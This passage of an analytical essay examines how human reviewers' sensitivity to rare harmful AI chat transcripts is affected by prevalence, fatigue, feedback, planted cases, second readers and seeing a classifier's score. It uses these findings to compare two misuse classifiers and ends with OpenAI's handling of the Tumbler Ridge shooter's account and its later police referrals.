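The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because everyone in the session knew it was an experiment. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate there comes from 50 readings. The true rate could be from 18% to 45%.

The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory. Each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader, usually more if it is harmful, and the reader calls it harmful when the suspicion passes a threshold t. If suspicion follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for benign items and d′ for harmful ones, then:

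s = Φ(d′ − t)

f = Φ(−t)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. d′ measures how well a reader can tell the two kinds of item apart, wherever the threshold is. Psychologists often call it "sensitivity", but "discrimination" is a clearer name. A reader who expects few targets sets a higher threshold, which increases misses and reduces false alarms without changing discrimination.

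The mammography results don't quite fit this. Radiologists' false alarms fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic. If the threshold alone had moved, they should have fallen to about 10%. Perhaps the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from non-cancers in the clinic, but the 20% comes from 10 false alarms in 50 readings, which is too few to be sure.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a prevalence between 1% and 30% with one near 50%. At low prevalence, people's thresholds for reporting a target were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably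 smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

Reviewers may be more likely to miss a rare kind of harm, even when harmful transcripts as a whole are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap could reflect how hard particular items were to see, but the result is still worrying for a queue that mixes common and rare harms. If 500 transcripts include 48 frauds and two weapons requests, a tenth of the queue is harmful but only 0.4% of it is weapons requests. Reviewers used to finding fraud might overlook the weapons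 requests.

### Categories can widen as examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. In the only one of their seven experiments that used text, they asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments, which averaged 25 words. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps to about 4%. By the end, the second group was rejecting ambiguous proposals that it would have approved at the start, while the first group's judgments hadn't changed.

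The same thing happened when people judged whether dots were blue and blue dots became rare. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent it, and neither did paying them to stay consistent.

So rarity can increase misses, as in the scans, or false alarms, as on the ethics board. Feedback may explain the difference. When people are told after every answer whether they were right, they mostly learn that "no" was correct, which makes them stricter about saying "yes". People who keep answering "no" without feedback may start to doubt their idea of the target and widen it. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every item increased the shift towards strictness by about one standard deviation.

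*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* adds that feedback can determine the direction of the effect when people don't already know how common the targets are. If they do know, they may become stricter without any feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the share of cancerous cells in each block and got no feedback during the main test. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells.

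Experience might matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were stricter when fractures were rare, while novices were more lenient. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.04), and in the blood-cell experiments, feedback made both experts and novices stricter.

### Which effect fits the reading of transcripts?

Reviewing a transcript can involve both kinds of task. In a long agent session, a reviewer has to search for a few suspicious steps among hundreds of ordinary ones. A reviewer reading a short chat about debt collection may see every line at once and only have to decide whether it counts as a scam. When harm is rare, reviewers therefore seem more likely to miss it in long sessions and to broaden what they count as harmful when judging short borderline chats.

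Reviewers also know roughly how rare misuse is. They may hear about wrongful confirmations, because banned users can appeal, but appeals don't tell them about the fraud they missed. Both facts should make reviewers more reluctant to confirm misuse, so misses are probably the bigger problem overall. Reviewers seem most likely to widen their category of misuse after its prevalence drops suddenly, for example when a provider bans a large group of obvious scammers and the queue fills up with borderline chats.

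The evidence from realistic text is weak. Kaspersky describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 33 students each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the student's group. The attacks were more likely to succeed when they were rare. But students in the 1% group saw only three attacks each, so if the groups were equal in size, that group's result depends on about 33 attacks.

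*An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails, at prevalences of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Misses, thresholds and discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups. This doesn't rule out a moderate effect, but it does mean that a plan for reviewing text shouldn't use the 30% miss rate from baggage scans.

Reviewing transcripts differs even more from the laboratory tasks. In most of these experiments people answer within seconds, while a transcript can take minutes to read and a reviewer can go back over it. The extra time might reduce hasty misses, but the length also gives reviewers more chances to skim. No public experiment seems to have varied the share of harmful AI transcripts in a reviewer's queue, although a provider could easily run one.

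### What this does to classifiers A and B

How rare harmful transcripts seem to a reviewer depends on their share of the review queue. Only 0.01% of transcripts in the invented log are harmful, but the classifier raises that to 6% or 12% in the queue. Most of the experiments compare a much wider range of rates than 6% to 12%.

The mammography figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Sensitivity there fell by 18 points as prevalence went from 50% to 1%. If sensitivity falls linearly with prevalence, going from 12% to 6% lowers it by about two points. If it falls linearly with the log odds of prevalence, the drop is about three points, from 80% on B's queue to 77% on A's. Staff would then confirm 48 harmful transcripts a day with B and 23 with A, a gap of 25. The gap would be 23 if sensitivity were 77% on both queues, so the low-prevalence effect adds only about two transcripts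 a day to B's lead.

The extra catches aren't free either. If they come from a lower threshold, they bring extra false alarms. The next table sets d′ at 2 and compares thresholds of 1.5 and 1.3. That difference is deliberately large, nearly three times what the mammography figures suggest for this step:

| Effect of rarity on reviewers | A: confirmed catches | A: wrongful confirmations | B: confirmed catches | B: wrongful confirmations |
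|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 1.5 for both) | 21 | 31 | 41 | 29 |
| Stricter when rarer (1.5 for A, 1.3 for B) | 21 | 31 | 45 | 43 |
| Category widens when rarer (1.3 for A, 1.5 for B) | 23 | 45 | 41 | 29 |

In the second row, B gains four catches and 13 or 14 wrongful confirmations. In the third, A gains two catches and about 14 wrongful confirmations because the category widens. B confirms far more misuse in every row, so a provider can choose B without knowing which effect is occurring.

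Rarity could cause much larger errors in reviewing the random samples that a provider needs to estimate recall. Below B's cut, only 40 of 999,500 transcripts are harmful, which is rarer than in almost any experiment. Suppose reviewers recognise 92% of the harmful transcripts in B's queue and 27% of those in the sample, like the players in the game. The provider would confirm 55 catches and, on average, estimate 11 misses. It would therefore estimate recall at about 84%, when the true figure is 60%. As a precaution, the provider could mix the sampled transcripts into the ordinary queue without marking them, so that reviewers never face a long run in which they expect to find nothing.

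### Planted cases

Many countries already require airports to plant known cases using a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a weapon or explosive to a real bag's X-ray and tells screeners when they have spotted it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for rare letters. A quarter of the displays contained a planted letter, and the students got feedback after each of those displays. They found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0% without planted ones. False alarms did not rise significantly.

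In another experiment, only one of the two target letters ever appeared in the planted displays. People got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the first experiment suggests this happened because planted letters drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. If the same is true of text, planting romance scams would not help reviewers find weapons requests.

When the number of reads is fixed, each planted case replaces a real transcript. B spreads harmful transcripts evenly over the queue. If a quarter of the 500 reads go to planted cases, staff read 375 real transcripts, of which 45 are harmful, and confirm 34 at a sensitivity of 75.6%. Without planted cases, they would read 60 harmful transcripts and confirm 41 at a sensitivity of 68%. With B, planting increases the number confirmed only if it gives the same improvement in sensitivity while using less than a tenth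 of the reads. Planting a quarter of the reads does increase the number confirmed with A, whose 30 harmful transcripts are all at the top of the queue, but staff still confirm more using B without planted cases.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two schemes at equal workload. In the first, two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. The second removed one of the first two readers and used the time saved for planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Hits went up with the planted targets, but false alarms probably did too, and neither of two experiments gave convincing evidence that discrimination improved. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial. Their readers were small groups of volunteers looking at simple shapes, so the results cast doubt on planting targets but don't settle whether it helps.

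Planted cases are easier to justify as a way to measure reviewer sensitivity. Planting ten a day for 20 days gives 200 readings, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 75% with a standard error of three points. With B, reviewers would find about one fewer harmful transcript a day as a result. But the estimate will be too high if the provider plants only old transcripts that reviewers have already confirmed as harmful, because these leave out the kinds of misuse that reviewers fail to recognise.

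### Second readers

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different transcripts. If each independently recognises 68% of harmful transcripts and either can confirm a case, together they recognise about 90% (1 − 0.32²), but false alarms nearly double. If both have to agree, they recognise only 46%.

Researchers disagree about how independent searchers' misses are. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher in a pair misses a target, the other usually does too, as Chen and Howe note. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including paired searchers. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and the bursts also raised false alarms. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026)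 tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Two people's minds are unlikely to wander during the same transcript, so a second reader should catch many such misses, though this reasoning doesn't extend to subtle or well-disguised misuse.

Reading everything twice also halves the number of transcripts that 500 reads can cover. The table assumes that a single reader recognises 68% of harmful transcripts in either queue:

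| Use of 500 reads | A: confirmed catches | B: confirmed catches |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for 500 transcripts | 20 | 41 |
| One reader for 375, plus 125 planted cases | 23 | 34 |
| Two readers for 250, with independent misses | 27 | 27 |
| Two readers for 250, where the second finds a third of what the first missed | 24 | 24 |

Double reading removes B's advantage, because each classifier has 30 harmful transcripts in its top 250. The provider therefore has to decide whether staff will read each transcript once or twice before it compares classifiers, since catches at 500 is the wrong measure for a team that reads 250 transcripts twice.

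If the provider has capacity for 1,000 reads a day, having a second reader review the top 500 transcripts catches far more harmful ones than reading the next 500. The 40 harmful transcripts that B ranks below the top 500 are spread evenly between ranks 501 and 200,000, so reading the next 500 would find only about one every ten days. A second reading of the top 500 would raise confirmed catches from 41 to 54 a day if the two readers' misses are independent, or to 47 if the second reader finds only a third of the harmful transcripts the first reader missed.

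Adding more readers and taking a majority vote can increase misses. When Epping and colleagues combined seven judgements of each blood cell this way, errors fell in most conditions, but misses rose at 10% prevalence, where the average person missed just over half of the cancerous cells. If each reader is more likely to miss a case than to recognise it, adding readers makes the majority more likely to miss it. The harmful share of A's and B's queues is close to that 10%, though nobody knows whether trained transcript reviewers miss close to half of the harmful transcripts.

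### Changing the feedback or the page

Feedback after every item can make the low-prevalence effect worse, but a provider can choose which items come with feedback. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous, and the share among images with feedback was either 20% or 50%. Workers in the 50% group missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Items with feedback use up reads like any other planted case, so the arithmetic above applies to them too.

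False feedback that people missed targets also reduces the effect in the laboratory, but a provider is unlikely to do this to its staff for long. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a target.

Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses in the field experiment, and it takes no extra reads. The provider can then set the threshold itself and send a transcript rated 30% to a second reader, but not one rated 1%.

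Another approach is to make harmful passages easier to find. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) describes an experiment at Google in which a language model highlighted relevant passages for people who check content against the company's policies. Their precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Lowering the threshold for flagging content would normally raise recall but reduce precision, so the highlights probably helped reviewers tell violations from acceptable content. The experiment didn't vary prevalence, and highlights could lead reviewers to miss more of the misuse that the model doesn't detect, if they skim unmarked text. A provider could check for this by planting cases in which the highlights are missing or in the wrong place.

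## Do reading order, fatigue and the decision to act change the answer?

A reviewer who works down the queue from the highest score is usually fresher for the first transcript than for the last. That should help classifier A more than B, because A's 30 catches are all in the first 30 places, while B's 60 are spread over all 500. Average precision is also higher for A, so reviewer fatigue might justify using that metric, which nothing so far has done.

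### How fast would people have to tire?

Let s(p) be the probability that a reviewer recognizes a harmful transcript when it is the p-th one they read. The expected number of harmful transcripts the reviewer confirms is the sum of s(p) over the positions of the harmful transcripts in the reading order.

Suppose one person reads the whole queue, and sensitivity falls evenly from 0.9 at the first transcript to 0.3 at the last. A's harmful transcripts all come early, when sensitivity averages 0.88, so the reviewer confirms about 26 of the 30. Sensitivity averages 0.6 for B's harmful transcripts, so the reviewer confirms about 36 of the 60. The reviewer still confirms more with B, although fatigue reduces B's total far more than A's.

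A steeper early fall can reverse this. Suppose instead that sensitivity starts at 0.9 and halves every h transcripts:

| Sensitivity halves every | Sensitivity at the 500th transcript | A: confirmed catches | B: confirmed catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 transcripts | 0.38 | 26 | 36 |
| 200 transcripts | 0.16 | 26 | 26 |
| 100 transcripts | 0.03 | 24 | 15 |
| 50 transcripts | 0.001 | 22 | 8 |

A overtakes B if the reviewer's sensitivity halves faster than about every 200 transcripts. At that rate, the reviewer would recognise only about one in six harmful transcripts by the end of the queue.

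Even then, choosing A by average precision would be right more or less by luck, because A scores higher however fast reviewers tire. The earlier classifier with a harmful transcript at every fifth rank has an average precision of 0.20 against A's 0.30, but if sensitivity halves every 200 transcripts, the reviewer confirms about 42 harmful transcripts with it and 26 with A. A overtakes it only when sensitivity halves about every 100 transcripts or faster. A provider that knows how its reviewers tire should weight each catch by s(p) and add up the weights.

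The 200 also refers to transcripts that one person reads without recovering from fatigue. At two minutes each, 500 transcripts take nearly 17 hours, so several people would have to share them. If the provider assigns the ranked transcripts to ten people in turn, each person reads 50, and A's harmful transcripts are among the first three each person reads. Sensitivity would then have to halve every 20 transcripts for A to catch up. Fatigue matters more for very short items. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a figure of 600 to 800 items a day for platform moderators, and at that pace one person could finish 500 in a shift.

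### What happens over a long watch

Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watched for brief signals and detected fewer as time went on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15.

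An early decline in the reviewer's sensitivity may come too early to favor A, because A's 30 harmful transcripts take an hour to read at two minutes each. If sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over the first half-hour and then stayed there, the reviewer would confirm about 18 harmful transcripts with A and 30 with B.

Reviewers' sensitivity seems to decline much less at work than the table requires. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* analysed about 3 million readings of screening mammograms. Modelled sensitivity fell from 88.7% at the tenth image in a batch to 87.7% at the sixtieth. If that rate continued, sensitivity would halve only after about 3,000 images. The rate of correctly detected cancers was almost twice as high in the first three positions as after the 66th, probably because the later images included fewer cancers. If severe fatigue had caused the difference, missed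 cancers should have become more common, but they didn't.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a trial of reading order that covered 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. Two experts examined each woman's mammograms, and in the trial arm the second expert read the batch in reverse order so that the two would be tired for different women. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that this was not effective. Fatigue may have more effect on very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, whose rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier.

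Transcripts are text, and the evidence on text is thinner and mixed:

- In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw pairs of texts and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the text from the control group 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session and 46.0% in the last. But they were close to guessing throughout, so there was little accuracy for fatigue to take away.
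- In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), people checked social-network profiles for fake accounts. Everyone sped up. Experts stayed as accurate as before, while crowd workers tended to get worse.
- *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' quality stayed consistent through long runs of one task. They could stop whenever they liked, which a reviewer on a shift can't.

Reviewers may also get less careful over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues say they can't rule out that the agents got better. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient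 about everything. If transcript reviewers become less careful in the same way, they will miss more harmful transcripts at every rank, and B will keep its lead.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that a decline in detection over a long watch can come from worse discrimination, a stricter threshold or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline comes from a stricter threshold. The mammogram readings fit that argument, since false positives also became rarer later in the batch. A provider could correct for a stricter threshold by asking reviewers for probabilities, as in the cell-labelling experiment.

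### Shuffling the queue

A provider can remove the effect of order by giving reviewers the 500 transcripts in random order. Each harmful transcript then has the same average chance of recognition whichever classifier found it, so B confirms twice as many as A however fast people tire. Shuffling doesn't change B's own expected total, because its catches are already spread evenly:

| | A in rank order | A shuffled | B in either order |
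|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 read, sensitivity falls evenly | 26 | 18 | 36 |
| All 500 read, sensitivity halves every 100 | 24 | 8 | 15 |
| Reading stops after 250, same even fall | 26 | 11 | 23 |

Shuffling simplifies the comparison by removing A's advantage. In the second row, the best choice is A in rank order, and a provider that shuffled first would miss this. Whenever harmful transcripts are denser near the top of the ranking and reviewers tire, they confirm the most harmful transcripts by reading in rank order.

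Shuffling loses A more confirmed catches if reviewers stop early, because the unread half of a shuffled queue contains half of A's harmful transcripts. Shuffling within blocks avoids most of this loss. If reviewers read the top 100 in random order, then the next 100 the same way, A loses only about one confirmed catch a day. With perfect readers, A and B tie at 250 reviews in rank order, and the even decline moves the tie to about 310.

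The better reason to shuffle is that a reviewer who knows the order also knows what the classifier thought.

### Seeing the classifier's opinion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much AI suggestions influence people who label text. In a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, groups of five read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes applied. When workers didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they did see them, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. All five agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without seeing the suggestions, and on 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

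The themes were ambiguous, the people labelling them had no special training, and the suggestion they saw was a label. A score or a place in a queue is a vaguer hint, and I know of no public experiment in which reviewers saw an AI transcript's rank. But it would probably bias reviewers in the same direction, making them too ready to confirm transcripts at the top of the queue and to dismiss those at the bottom.

 

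If reviewer sensitivity is 80%, staff confirm 24 harmful transcripts with A. They also confirm 24 of the 30 harmful transcripts in the top half of B's queue. B therefore loses its lead only if low ranks lead reviewers to dismiss every harmful transcript in the bottom half.

Anchoring does more damage to the data a provider uses to compare classifiers. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.47 when measured against unassisted labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If staff label transcripts while looking at the current classifier's scores, that classifier will seem better than it is, and a new one will have to beat an inflated figure. The people who label transcripts for a comparison should not see either classifier's scores.

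People may also trust a flag just because software raised it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing a problem that the software didn't flag. The classifier has flagged everything in a review queue, so the first error there means more wrongful confirmations. If the reviewer false alarm rate rose from 2% to 10%, staff would wrongly confirm 47 transcripts a day with A and 44 with B. That is bad for users but doesn't help to choose between the classifiers.

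It isn't clear how common over-reliance is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks like their own, and the evidence was much weaker in studies of this kind that did find over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

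Moderators do overrule software. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities in *The Gray Area*. In 93% of disputes where a bot acted first and a person last, the person had restored something the bot removed. But these are only the cases where somebody objected, and the logs can't show how many wrong removals moderators accepted or never looked at.

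The provider can ask reviewers to decide before they see the score, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The provider can then use the score to look for mistakes. *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review* reports such a check on 5,749 records that people had screened for a review of animal studies. Researchers rechecked the 75 records where the classifier and the human label differed most, and changed the human decision on 47, including 36 that people had wrongly excluded. Rechecking a few dozen high-scored transcripts that reviewers dismissed would use little of a 500-read budget and might recover some of what tired reviewers missed.

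### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

All these calculations assume that each transcript has a true label, but moderators often can't agree on one. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. The communities they studied were mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs, so the share may be lower elsewhere. *Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators reviewed old comments again, with disagreement in 23% and 13% of cases.

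Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 among the annotators in the hate speech study above. *BAN-PL* (2023) reports 0.59 among the moderators of Wykop, a Polish website, when they judged texts without context. In their normal work, five moderators assess each reported item with its context and usually split 5–0 or 4–1. Giving transcript reviewers the surrounding conversation probably also helps them agree.

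At disagreement rates of 13% to 23%, reviewers would disagree about 65 to 115 transcripts in a queue of 500, which is more than B's 60 catches. Those rates are probably too high for a queue full of plainly innocent transcripts, but the number of catches can still depend heavily on who reviews them. If everyone accepts A's 30 catches because they are blatant, A overtakes B only if a second reviewer would reject more than half of B's 60. A provider can check this by having two people independently read a sample of each classifier's confirmed cases.

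The disputed cases in Alipour and colleagues' data often involved behavior, such as trolling, where the user's intent was hard to read. Reviewers also have to judge intent when someone writes to a chatbot about violence, but there they must also decide what to do.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

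O'Leary wrote in her 26 February letter to the Canadian government that an automated system detected the account and the company sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. She said OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it.

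In the terms used so far, this was a catch. The classifier ranked the account high enough for people to read it, and they recognised a violation. A better ranking could not have changed the decision that followed. Expected confirmed catches were s × T. If a is the chance that the company takes a given action on a case it has recognised, then:

Expected actions = s × T × a

If the criteria for a police referral exclude a certain kind of case, a is zero for that kind, and doubling the number of harmful transcripts of that kind in the queue leads to no more referrals.

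Before it wrote the letter, OpenAI changed the criteria to allow for a user who poses an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The letter also says that OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after her name became public, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return. Better detection might have helped there, mainly by linking the accounts.

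British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody can know that, and outsiders have had little evidence for judging the reviewers' decision. OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), but it has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News.

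A lower threshold for referral means more calls to the police about people who were never going to hurt anyone. If a mistaken referral does a hundredth of the harm that a correct one prevents, referral is worthwhile when the chance of violence is above about 1%. If the fraction is a tenth, the threshold rises to about 9%. Average precision and catches at K don't measure this ratio of harms.

Limited capacity after review can also affect the choice of classifier. OpenAI sends a limited subset of cases to a more detailed investigation before any referral. Suppose a provider's investigators can take 20 cases a day. With a reviewer sensitivity of 80%, A supplies 24 cases a day and B supplies 48, so either provides enough to use all the investigators' capacity. B's extra cases still allow more bans and give investigators a wider choice of serious cases, but they don't lead to more investigations.

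### Over 200 police referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the announcement leaves out which countries and agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, and how many conversations they came from. There is also no figure for any earlier quarter, so we can't tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals.

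The announcement says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports in support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have prevented a murder, or it may have wrongly led to his detention.

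The most useful missing number for judging the review process is how many cases reviewers considered referring but didn't. Two hundred referrals out of 250 cases considered would suggest a very different threshold from 200 out of 20,000. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures the report will contain.
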